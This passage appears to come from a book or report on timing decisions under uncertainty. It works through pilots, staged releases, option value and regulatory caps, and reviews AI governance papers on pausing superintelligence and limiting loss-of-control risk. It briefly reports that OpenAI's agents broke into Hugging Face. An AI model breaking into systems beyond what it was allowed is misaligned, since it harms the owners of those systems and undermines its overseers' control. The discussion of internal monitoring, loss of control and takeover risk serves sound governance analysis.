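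Perplexity is easy for a company to measure, and it may change before anyone sees a dangerous ability. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, notes that Pachocki accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity misses improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. For now, perplexity would be a poor basis for a rule that competitors have to trust.

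### Who can hold a planner to a trigger

A planner who sets the trigger, reads the signpost and decides how to respond can back out of the commitment at any stage. The drawbacks of acting are also most obvious when the trigger is reached, because customers are waiting and staff have plans, while the harm is still only a possibility. A vague trigger makes backing out easier. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, argues that the High level for cyberattacks is vague and that OpenAI doesn't make clear how much proof of safety would be enough. Fortune (2025) reported that the same framework lets OpenAI consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival has already released a similar one.

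Anthropic shows its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously, and pays for an outside review about once a year. But that review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were safe.

The law gives outsiders a little more power. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company manages severe risks, and is meant to satisfy a California law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, but those are promises that the company can change.

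Developers have a reasonable argument for this freedom, since people who set a trigger early may know too little to set it well. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required stronger safeguards for any model that reached a certain ability to copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, the company decided that this level of ability did not require those safeguards. It also found that the required testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. Keeping both rules would have diverted effort from real dangers.

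Recalculating a trigger can also justify changing it. If planners learn that a missed danger would cause a loss of 4 instead of 20, they should raise the trigger from 5 percent to 20 percent. But a company that is about to cross a threshold has a strong motive to conclude that the threshold was wrong. Planners can reduce this problem by reviewing triggers at fixed times, as the Environment Agency does for the Thames, and by requiring approval for any change from someone who doesn't profit from the delay or the release. They can also let people quickly replace a test that is no longer useful, while making it harder to weaken the action that follows.

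It helps if the planned action goes ahead unless someone stops it. OpenAI uses this approach in its internal monitoring. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity, even without proof that anything is wrong. The benefits agency could do the same by writing into its contract that the AI system goes out of use if its error rate passes 5 percent, unless a minister publicly decides to keep it. The system then couldn't stay in use just because nobody acted, though the minister could still make a bad decision.

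## Acting without committing

The benefits agency can agree to stop using its AI system if the error rate passes 5 percent, but it can't measure that rate until some caseworkers use the system. Many warning signs likewise appear only once a technology is in use. Planners therefore often do best to start with limited use that they can still undo, rather than going ahead fully or holding off completely.

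### Two ways of learning

Planners can learn some things about a technology by waiting, but others only by using it, as in Collingridge's dilemma. If judges are about to rule on another agency's case, a benefits agency can wait to find out whether the courts will let AI draft its decisions. But it has to try the drafts to find out whether its own caseworkers will read them carefully on a Friday afternoon.

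Laboratory tests can reveal some of what would otherwise be learned through use. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that they work when a product behaves similarly inside and outside the laboratory, and notes that such testing is common for drugs and building codes. They are less reliable when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but still change how people behave once millions of them use it. A test can also be too pessimistic. It might find that AI demotivates students by making their work harder to assess, but miss the benefits of personal tuition over several years.

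When a company learns by waiting, it often learns from another company that went ahead. In the running example, outside researchers test similar systems, which somebody had to build first. If every company waited for the others, there would be much less to learn from.

### What a pilot is worth

Suppose the company in the running example can spend the first year on a pilot with a few customers, who agree that it can end at any time. The pilot costs 1. The researchers' verdict alone is right 80 percent of the time, but adding the pilot's results lets the company judge correctly 95 percent of the time. Waiting and following that judgement is worth 18 × 0.95 − 6 = 11.1, or 10.1 after paying for the pilot. Deploying now is worth 9 and waiting without a pilot is worth 8.4, so the company should run the pilot.

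The company should pay at most 2.1 for the pilot, the difference between 11.1 and the 9 it could get by deploying now. A pilot costing 2.5 would still be better than plain waiting, but deploying now would be better than either. A pilot costing 1 is worth running only if it raises accuracy to at least 89 percent.

Small pilots can easily miss rare faults. If a serious fault affects one customer in 1,000, a pilot with 100 customers has only about a 10 percent chance of including anyone affected. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 3,000 customers. A pilot with a small share of users also can't reveal faults that appear only when almost everyone uses the same system, as when thousands of firms rely on one AI model to set prices.

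### How large the first step should be

In a *staged release*, a company lets more people use a system as evidence builds up. The early stages earn money, but the company may not be able to undo them. (Published model weights are hard to release in stages, because one early user can copy them for everyone else.)

Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible users who adopt the technology. Suppose this is true in the running example and there are no outside researchers. The company deploys to a share *x* of its customers this year and can't withdraw the system from them. Next year it deploys to the rest unless it has found a problem. The plan is worth:

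9*x* + (1 − *x*) × [12 − 6 × (1 − *x*)] = 6 + 9*x* − 6*x*²

The first term covers the customers who get the system now. The second covers those who get it next year, when the company avoids part of the expected loss of 6 because it may have discovered the problem.

| Share of customers in the first year | Value of the plan |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 25% | 7.9 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 75% | 9.4 |
| All | 9 |

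The best first stage is a release to 75 percent of the customers, because a small release provides little evidence. If a release to a tenth of the customers were certain to reveal any problem, the company should start with a tenth, and the plan would be worth 11.7. Planners who design a staged release should therefore ask how quickly the evidence improves as the number of users grows.

Learning from use can also justify a release that looks bad on average. If a failure costs 40 instead of 15, deploying to everyone now is worth −1, and a company that couldn't learn from use should never deploy. But releasing the system to about 59 percent of customers is worth 1.6, because the company can withhold it from the rest if it finds a problem. This fits Gans's general results, which compare a planner who can learn with one who can't. A planner is optimistic here if adoption looks worthwhile on average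 before anyone learns more.

| | Learning from use | Learning in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption can be reversed | Adopt faster | No change |
| Adoption can't be reversed | Slower if optimistic, possibly faster if pessimistic | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The advice for pessimists is hard to accept when the harm is severe. The company would be exposing most of its customers to a system it expects to do more harm than good, partly so the others could benefit from what it learned. Before doing that, it should look for a less harmful way to learn, such as a pilot it can end.

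### Why a better technology might spread more slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion than Gans, mainly because they assume that people learn by waiting. In their model, every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be harmful. If it is, a disaster will reveal this at an unknown time, which doesn't depend on how many industries have switched. Each industry that has switched may then be unable to switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

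An industry should switch when the extra output it would gain this year is greater than:

chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss from being stuck

Industries in which the technology could do little harm pass this test early, while those in which it could do great harm should wait until a disaster seems very unlikely. The best path is therefore gradual and typically speeds up later.

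Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a technology that has a 20 percent chance of being harmful. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the industries using the technology are stuck with it. The damage is between one and five times the output each industry gets from the technology. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and people discount the future at 4 percent a year. Without a disaster, the estimated chance that the technology is harmful falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. Their formula then gives these dates for two rates of improvement:

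| | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First industries switch | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half have switched | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All have switched | Year 43 | Year 59 |

The faster-improving technology gets an earlier start because it soon outperforms the old one, but it takes 16 years longer to reach every industry. The spread is slower partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology's quality, so an industry stuck with a rapidly improving technology suffers rapidly growing harm. Delay also sacrifices a smaller share of a technology's value when the technology improves quickly, because more of that value lies in the distant future.

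The surprising result depends on damage growing in this way. Acemoglu and Lensman show in an online appendix that if the damage stays fixed, a faster-improving technology should spread sooner, and adoption is much quicker in both cases. They think growing damage is the more natural assumption for AI. That seems right for cyberattacks, since a more capable model can help an attacker do more, but less so for harm from a model's mistakes, which may become rarer as models improve.

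The dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20 percent by doubling a survey figure for existential risk from AI, and they stress that nobody knows the right values. They also acknowledge that early adoption may help people learn, which is Gans's main point. They and Gans disagree mostly about where the evidence will come from, and the source can differ between two questions about the same AI system. Before the system's release, researchers may be able to test whether it helps with cyberattacks, but they can learn much less that way about how it will affect children's schooling.

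Acemoglu and Lensman also find that unregulated firms tend to adopt too early, because other people bear part of the damage. They may even adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could harm democracy while making money for a social media platform. A government could correct this with a different tax for each industry, but it would need very detailed information. A simpler policy is a *regulatory sandbox*, which in their model keeps the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a set date and lets the others use it.

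### A speed limit

A regulator usually knows less than the company it regulates, and may not know how quickly the company is learning. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning by waiting and learning by doing, and ask which policy would best protect the public in the worst case. They arrive at a cap on how far the company can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Below the cap, the company pays no tax and can expand as slowly as it likes.

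The regulator sets the cap by working out how quickly it would expand the technology if it were in charge and knew only what it knows now. Suppose society would gain 10 from the next expansion if the technology is safe and lose 40 if it is harmful, while the company would gain 10 or lose 10. Society is better off expanding if the chance of harm is below 20 percent, but the company wants to expand if that chance is below 50 percent.

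A company that privately puts the chance of harm at 60 percent will stop before it reaches the cap, as society would want. If it instead puts the chance at 30 percent, it will want to continue when society would prefer to stop, but the cap limits how far it can go. On average, the company's private knowledge can therefore only improve on the regulator's own plan. If the company has no private knowledge, no policy can do better than that plan. The cap therefore gives the best worst-case guarantee.

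A tax on each unit of expansion doesn't give the same protection. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) used an earlier model that included only learning by doing. It found that a company under such a tax might keep expanding because the absence of bad news left it just confident enough to continue, with no limit on the possible loss to society.

The 2026 proof assumes that the technology is either good or bad and that expansion is permanent. It also assumes that the company knows at least as much as the regulator and never gives harm more weight, relative to benefits, than society does. That last assumption can fail for a vaccine maker that would have to pay for every injury but would earn only a small part of what the vaccine is worth to the public. Such a company might expand too slowly, and a cap can't make it go faster. The model also has only one company, and the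 regulator must be able to measure that company's expansion and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them.

Koh and Sanguanmoo do show that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, their cap is the only one of the policies with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later with a clearly better one. This is an advantage because planners often drop commitments when the time comes to act on them. A cap can also give people time to make a technology safer, and Koh and Sanguanmoo find that their result still holds when this is possible.

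In 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that, in hindsight, this "seems premature", because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Even without that accident, a good outcome would be weak evidence that the risk was worth taking, and in their own method they judge a policy by the worst that could happen.

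### Keeping alternatives within reach

A company can also make a large step easier to correct by using a *modular* design, which lets the owner replace one part of the system without rebuilding the rest. If the benefits agency keeps its records and error checks separate from the supplier's AI model, it can replace the model without starting again.

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) works out how modular a system should be before a firm commits to it. The firm can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait, while the best available AI keeps improving. Its yearly benefit is its skill in using AI multiplied by the quality of the AI. If it deploys now, it captures only part of next year's improvement, though a more modular system captures more. A pilot earns nothing, but it builds skill that the firm can use with next year's best model.

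In Tewari's example, the AI has a quality of 1 today and deployment costs 2. A pilot costs 0.12 and raises the firm's skill from 0.8 to 1.2. The last column, calculated from Tewari's formula, shows how much of the improvement a system must capture for deploying now to be the best choice.

| Expected quality next year | Deploy now, capturing 20% of the improvement | Pilot | Wait | Share needed to justify deploying now |
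|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 66% |
| 1.8 | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 48% |
| 2.4 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 73% |

When the expected quality rises from 1.8 to 2.4, the pilot gains value faster than a deployed system does, so a system must be more modular to be worth deploying now. Rapid progress can therefore be a reason to experiment more and commit less.

Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, a firm that invests in AI and business software, and discloses that it may hold investments affected by these themes. The numbers are illustrative, and Tewari has not tested the model on data. The model also leaves out the drawbacks of modularity, although Tewari accepts that a modular system can be slower, more complicated and more expensive. The practical advice is still sensible. A pilot should teach the firm things that will remain useful when the AI model changes, such as which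 cases need human judgement. The firm also needs a rule for when to expand the pilot and when to stop it, or the pilot may become a permanent expense.

Developing more than one technology at a time also keeps alternatives available. Suppose the company in the running example waits for researchers who are always right, and could also develop a second system with its own 60 percent chance of working. If the two systems succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 84 percent, and waiting is worth 0.84 × 20 = 16.8 instead of 12. The second system is then worth up to 4.8, but it is worth nothing if both systems use the same underlying model and would fail together.

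Gans argues that markets and scientific competition concentrate AI research on too few designs, so by the time a harm appears, the leading design may be too far ahead for anyone to switch. He suggests public funding for neglected designs. His other 2024 paper, on the direction of innovation, found that extra research on the leading design can be the better investment. The case for developing designs in parallel is therefore strongest when the possible harm is large and the alternative is unlikely to cause the same harm.

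Planners can also reserve land or capacity, as the Environment Agency plans to do for possible barriers on the Thames. In the benefits agency's case, the AI system had an even chance of failing, and rehiring caseworkers would cost 4. Keeping the caseworkers on as a reserve avoids that cost if the system fails, so it is worth up to 0.5 × 4 = 2. The benefits agency pays for this reserve whether or not it needs it.

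An expiry date ends a permission unless someone renews it. A city might allow delivery robots on its pavements for three years, after which the council would have to vote to keep them. This makes it harder for a trial to become permanent just because nobody reviewed it. But a robot company may not build a local repair centre if its permission could end in three years. The council may also come to renew the permission without much thought.

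### Paying to keep an option

The World Health Organization (WHO) has had trouble keeping to deadlines for destroying the smallpox virus. Vaccination eradicated the disease, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, but laboratories in the United States and Russia still keep live samples. According to Grant's *WHO punts on smallpox*, WHO first planned to destroy them in 1993, then delayed under pressure from the United States and other developed countries.

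In 1999, member countries allowed the laboratories to keep the virus for research until 2002 at the latest, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000). But the research wasn't finished by then. The World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised "further, temporary, retention", and VOA reported that the countries had agreed not to set a new deadline. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) says they reaffirmed their earlier decisions in 2011, but the laboratories still have the virus. WHO inspected the American laboratory again in April and May 2026, as it does every two years.

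*6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026) summarises the serious arguments for and against destroying the smallpox stocks. Some scientists want to study how the virus evolved and how it affects the immune system. Unknown samples may also exist elsewhere, since workers found six forgotten vials from the 1950s in a Maryland laboratory in 2014. People who favour destruction reply that scientists already have the full genome and can make vaccines without the live virus. A review that WHO commissioned in 2010 concluded that the stocks served no essential public health purpose.

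Keeping the smallpox virus risks an escape that could be irreversible, even though postponing destruction always looks cautious because the laboratories could still destroy the virus next year. Most people are no longer protected by vaccination. If the chance of an escape were 1 in 10,000 each year, the total risk over the 33 years since 1993 would be about 1 in 300. Keeping the virus may also be less valuable than it was, because advances in synthetic biology might let a laboratory rebuild it from its genome. The same advances make destruction less useful, since they leave another way for the virus to return.

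Keeping the stocks may still be right. But "when the research is finished" is a poor condition for destroying them, because researchers can nearly always think of another useful study. It would have been easier to hold governments to a specific goal, such as approval of a particular drug.

People may also keep options because they dislike losing them. Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely tested this in *Keeping Doors Open* (2004) with a computer game. Players had a limited number of clicks, which they could use to earn money in any of three rooms or to move between them. The rooms paid about the same on average, so moving back and forth mostly wasted clicks. In one version, a room's door shrank and eventually disappeared while the player was elsewhere. Players in that version used more clicks moving between rooms to keep the doors open, and earned less as a result.

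Players in Shin and Ariely's experiment still tried to keep doors from disappearing when they had more practice or more information about what the rooms paid. They did so even when a single click would bring a door back, so that they lost almost nothing by letting it go. Shin and Ariely concluded that the players were probably trying to avoid a loss, not to stay flexible. The players risked only small sums, and governments may be more careful with large ones, but officials also have to explain to the public why they gave something up.

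Planners can guard against this by regularly recalculating what an option is worth. Suppose keeping the benefits agency's spare caseworkers costs 1 a year and is worth 4 if the AI system fails. When the system has an even chance of failing, keeping them is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the agency should do so. If several good years reduce the chance of failure to 5 percent, keeping them is worth only 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, and the agency should let them go.

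## When waiting costs more than it teaches

The benefits agency can see in its budget what it pays to keep spare caseworkers, but the losses from waiting are easier to miss. Before waiting another month, planners can compare what they expect to learn or improve in that time with what they expect to lose. They should stop waiting when the expected loss is larger, even if they would still learn something.

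In the running example, the company could always deploy next year if it waited. In practice the chance may disappear, perhaps because the main customer signs a long contract for another product or a permit expires. If the chance survives the year with probability *s*, waiting for researchers who are always right is worth:

12 × *s*

Deploying now is worth 9, so the company should wait only if *s* is above 0.75. A 25 percent chance of losing the opportunity cancels the advantage of perfect information. Spread over a year, that is about 2.4 percent a month, which managers could easily overlook. If the researchers are right 95 percent of the time, waiting is worth 11.1 × *s*, and a 19 percent chance of loss cancels the advantage.

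The company may also be able to wait for less than a year. Suppose it can deploy in any month if the researchers' verdict is good then, and it earns 0.25 for each month that customers use the system during the first year. The verdict becomes more accurate quickly at first and then more slowly.

| Months waited | Accuracy of the verdict | Value if the chance is secure | Value if the company has a 2% risk of losing the chance each month |
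|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No verdict yet | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 85% | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 95% | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| 9 | 98% | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| 12 | 100% | 12.0 | 9.4 |

If there is no risk of losing the chance, the company does best to wait about nine months. Waiting from month 9 to month 12 would add 0.36 through a better verdict but lose 0.45 in earnings. With a 2 percent monthly risk of losing the chance, the company should act after about six months, even though the researchers could still give it useful information.

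### When acting and waiting are both irreversible

In the running example, the company that waits loses money and perhaps an opportunity, but does no lasting damage. Climate policy is harder because a government may be unable to recover the money it spends on cutting emissions, or to restore the earlier climate if it waits.

Suppose the government can spend 10 on cutting emissions now, or wait ten years until scientists know how severe warming will be. If warming is mild, the spending is wasted. If warming is severe, the government will spend the 10 in either case, but starting late causes an extra 15 in irreversible damage. Acting unnecessarily therefore loses 10, and waiting when warming is severe loses 15. By the rule for setting a trigger, the government should act now if the chance of severe warming is above 10/(10 + 15), or 40 percent.

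| | Wasted by acting if warming is mild | Lost by waiting if warming is severe | Act now if the chance of severe warming is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 15 | 40% |
| Cleaner air repays half the spending in any case | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| People can later undo the extra damage for 5 | 10 | 5 | 67% |

Which irreversibility matters more therefore depends on how likely each mistake is, how much of each loss people could recover, and how long the loss lasts. A power station wears out within decades, while some of the carbon dioxide from a coal fire stays in the air for many centuries.

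Economists who studied this in the 1990s found that the risk of irreversible climate damage did not always outweigh the risk of wasted investment. Charles Kolstad pointed out in 1996 that a government which learns that warming is severe can respond by cutting its later emissions. Its past emissions are a constraint only if it would now like its emissions to be below zero. In his calculations this hardly ever happened, whereas governments often regretted buying equipment for cutting emissions that they turned out not to need. The prospect of learning more was therefore a reason to invest somewhat less at first.

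In related work from 1997, Alistair Ulph and David Ulph found that the prospect of better information clearly favours lower emissions today if, even without that information, the government would later want to remove gases from the air but be unable to. Otherwise, the prospect of better information could favour either lower or higher emissions today.

Pindyck found in 2002 that greater uncertainty strengthened the case for delaying a policy to reduce a pollutant that builds up over time. In his model, adopting the policy commits the government at once to the cost of all future emissions cuts, while a short delay adds only a little pollution.

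That comparison changes if the government can start with a small policy, or if a short delay might take the climate past a threshold, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. These models also show only how the prospect of learning should change today's effort, so a government might be right to do a little less because it expects to know more in ten years, and still need to do a great deal.

### Evidence that arrives too late or never

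Asbestos typically causes cancer decades after people breathe it in. A government that waited for cancer cases before restricting a similar new material would allow exposure to continue for most of a working lifetime, and cases would keep rising for decades after it acted.

For rare disasters, the evidence may never be good enough. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of an accident is below 1 percent a year, a planner who relied only on the safety record would need about 300 years without an accident. Few technologies stay the same for that long. Evidence may also never come if nobody is collecting it, or if only the disaster itself would settle the question.

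The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared, or it may be too late to prevent the harm. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but the speed of AI progress makes it worse. A study that takes a year will describe a model three versions old if companies release a new one every four months.

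The evidence dilemma is less severe for measures that are easy to drop or that produce evidence themselves. A government that requires companies to report serious accidents will lose little if few accidents happen, and it will learn that they are rare. A ban on training larger models is a much harder choice because it would sacrifice a lot if the danger is small and might be useless if it comes late.

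### Bostrom's argument against long delays

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares what we would learn by delaying *superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, with what we would lose. He likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence, if it went well, could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing.

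His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people alive today can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If they could keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, they could expect about 1,400. Suppose a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone. It increases people's life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below 97 percent. The limit is so high because 1,400 years is so much more than 40. If people could expect only 60 years with superintelligence, instead of 40 without it, the limit would be 33 percent.

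People could also launch later, after more research has made AI safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk starts at *p*₀ and safety work reduces it at a steady rate *r*. (If the risk falls by 10 percent of its current level each year, *r* is about 0.105.) People die at a yearly rate of *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The delay that gives people the longest expected lives is:

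*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. It produces these delays, in years:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
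| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| *Risk at launch, if there is a delay* | *69%* | *19%* | *3%* | *1%* |

If a risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, it reaches 19 percent after 9.4 years. Another year of safety work would then reduce it by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and each would lose an 81 percent chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of about 2 points. After that, waiting loses more than it gains.

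In the model, the best delay is short when safety work is very fast, because the work is soon finished. When safety work is very slow, waiting achieves little, so the best launch date can come while the risk is still enormous. If the risk starts at 80 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the model's best launch date is after 14 years, when a launch would still be more likely than not to kill everyone.

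Bostrom then changes other assumptions. The optimal delay becomes longer if people care less about years in the distant future, or if they value each extra year less as their lives get longer. It becomes shorter if life after the launch is much better than life today. None of these changes makes a long delay optimal in most cases.

### Moving fast and pausing late

Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then pausing before using it widely. He assumes that safety research will speed up once the system exists, because researchers can study it directly and get its help. He imagines weeks or months of very fast progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then much slower work. Under these assumptions, the best pause often lasts from a few months to a few years. Speeding up development can even be worthwhile, because the period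 of faster safety research then starts sooner.

He also considers a version in which nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Researchers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another 20 percent, and the chance of failing a test equals the remaining risk. Such tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, but a very dangerous system will usually fail several. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

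Pausing late is risky if a system can do harm before its launch, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. It also requires developers to be willing to stop when the system looks most valuable. Bostrom's advice therefore best suits systems that people can contain while they study them, and developers who have committed to the pause in advance.

Bostrom says that his models don't support any particular policy without further argument, and he lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Research might move to secret projects or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively afterwards. A pause meant to be short could also become permanent, because the people in charge might always find a reason to wait a little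 longer. That would be a form of lock-in and could deprive people of AI's benefits for good.

### Whose lives count

All of these calculations consider only people alive today, so extinction counts as the loss of their remaining years. Bostrom states this restriction and leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

The restriction has a large effect on the answer. Suppose people valued the survival of humanity as much as 1,400 more years of their own lives, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. Launching now would then be worthwhile only if:

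(1 − *x*) × (1,400 + 1,400) > 40 + 1,400

The limit falls from 97 percent to 49 percent. If people valued humanity's survival as much as 10,000 years of their own lives, the limit would be 12 percent.

Critics have objected that people alive today care about the future, including their children's lives and whether humanity continues. Bostrom argues in his paper that concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, since people who want more time for their grandchildren's sake may also want a faster cure for their parents. He has also replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations. This is true, but people who care less about future generations can still care very much whether there are any.

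Another objection is that the model counts only the total years of life, not how they are distributed among people. Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the share of the population that a launch would kill. A launch certain to kill 96 of every 100 people and give the other four 1,400 years each would then pass the test, because 4 × 1,400 is more than 100 × 40. Most people would consider that launch monstrous, but the model treats it as equivalent to one with a 96 percent chance of killing everyone.

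Ordinary medical progress against ageing might also lengthen lives, and Bostrom accepts that this would justify a longer wait. He calculates the best length for a pause if death rates fell sharply, but doesn't estimate how likely such progress is. His main calculations also assume that a successful launch would benefit everyone, and leave out futures in which people survive but wish they hadn't.

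The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström describes the paper's position as accelerationism and calls it abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom has replied to such criticism that he doesn't endorse this moral view as a whole, but considers it one part of a more complicated view and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it means nobody should quote the 97 percent figure as an acceptable level of risk. The calculation does show that delay leads to deaths, which planners should count even if they give more weight to future generations.

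### Slowing AI down with a limit on delay

Governments could also slow AI development without stopping it. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, calls this "pacing" in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) and defines it as moderating when developers in a country, or worldwide, create AI above a given level of capability. The group published its proposals a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies called for work on the tools that pacing would need.

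Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes the group's four options:

- a temporary pause in improving the most advanced models, with all computing power used to serve customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, such as 70 and 25 percent
- a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, for example ones from nine months earlier
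- a limit on the risk each company may create, such as a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model to ask whether a government could promise to limit both the monthly risk of an irreversible loss of human control over AI and the length of delay. The limit on delay is one year, to stop a rival from catching up.

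Whether waiting helps depends on where the risk comes from. Some of it builds up each month that people run a model which might act against their intentions. The rest comes with each step to a more capable model, whose behaviour nobody yet knows. Slowing down adds more months of the first risk and leaves the risk per step unchanged.

Suppose a company develops a technology in ten steps, where each step adds a risk of 0.5 percent and each month adds 0.1 percent. If development takes ten months, the total risk is about 1 + 5 = 6 percent. If it takes twenty months, the total is about 2 + 5 = 7 percent. But if the company spends the first ten of those twenty months on safety research, before taking any steps, and that research halves every later risk, the total is about 1 + 3 = 4 percent. A delay therefore reduces the total risk only if people use the time to make later work safer.

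Gan turns this into a formula for the value of one more month:

value of a month = share of later risk that a month's research removes × risk still ahead − risk of standing still for a month

In these units, monthly risks can be added, and a total of 1.386 corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At the start of Gan's scenario, the value of a month is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. This value falls as development continues and becomes negative after 15.9 months. By then the current model is dangerous to run, and there is less future risk for new research to reduce.

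### Seventeen months of research in thirty

Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months, and three-quarters of the risk comes in the last three months. A one-year delay gives the company 30 months.

Without any safety research, the monthly risk from running the AI would by the end be about 57 times the limit. Researchers would have to halve the risk about 5.8 times to bring it down to the limit. Even with all the company's computing power, each halving would take about 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17.2 months.

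That fits within the 30 months available, but the company also has to develop the AI. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, the work would take more than 30 months, and the company could not keep both promises under any plan.

Gan proposes that the company spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follow its original 18-month development schedule. Because its computing power would quadruple in those 12 months, it could then keep to the schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research.

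This plan fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. At that level, it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the original scenario. Customers would lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, and they would get no service for the first 30 months. If safety research is between 57 and 69 percent as productive as assumed, Gan's results don't settle whether any plan would work.

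The limit on monthly risk would not give much protection by itself. In the scenario, it allows a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe each month across all companies. If the risk stayed at the limit for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. Gan's plan does much better because it keeps the risk far below the limit for most of that time.

Gan and Bostrom differ about when a pause does the most good. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause for safety research works best at the beginning, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Starting later becomes clearly better only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learned earlier no longer applies. The best pause then starts after 9.2 months and leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. Bostrom's advice to pause late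 also depends on safety research becoming much more productive once the final system exists. Researchers could test these assumptions now by checking how well safety methods developed for one generation of models work on the next.

Gan's percentages come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. The group supplied the 18 months, the year of possible delay and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe. It also judged that outside assessment of each company's risk, with a government limit, could reduce that chance to about 40 percent. Gan treated this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and worked backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it.

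Other forecasts of catastrophe are much lower. Gan cites one group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers whose median answers were 5 to 10 percent. A lower figure doesn't change the 17.2 months, because Gan lowers the monthly limit in the same proportion. If Gan kept the original limit, the company would need less safety research and could finish sooner.

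## When rivals can act first

In Gan's model, the one-year limit on delay represents the lead over a rival, but the rival makes no decisions. Real rivals watch each other, and a company may stop waiting because it expects a competitor to act.

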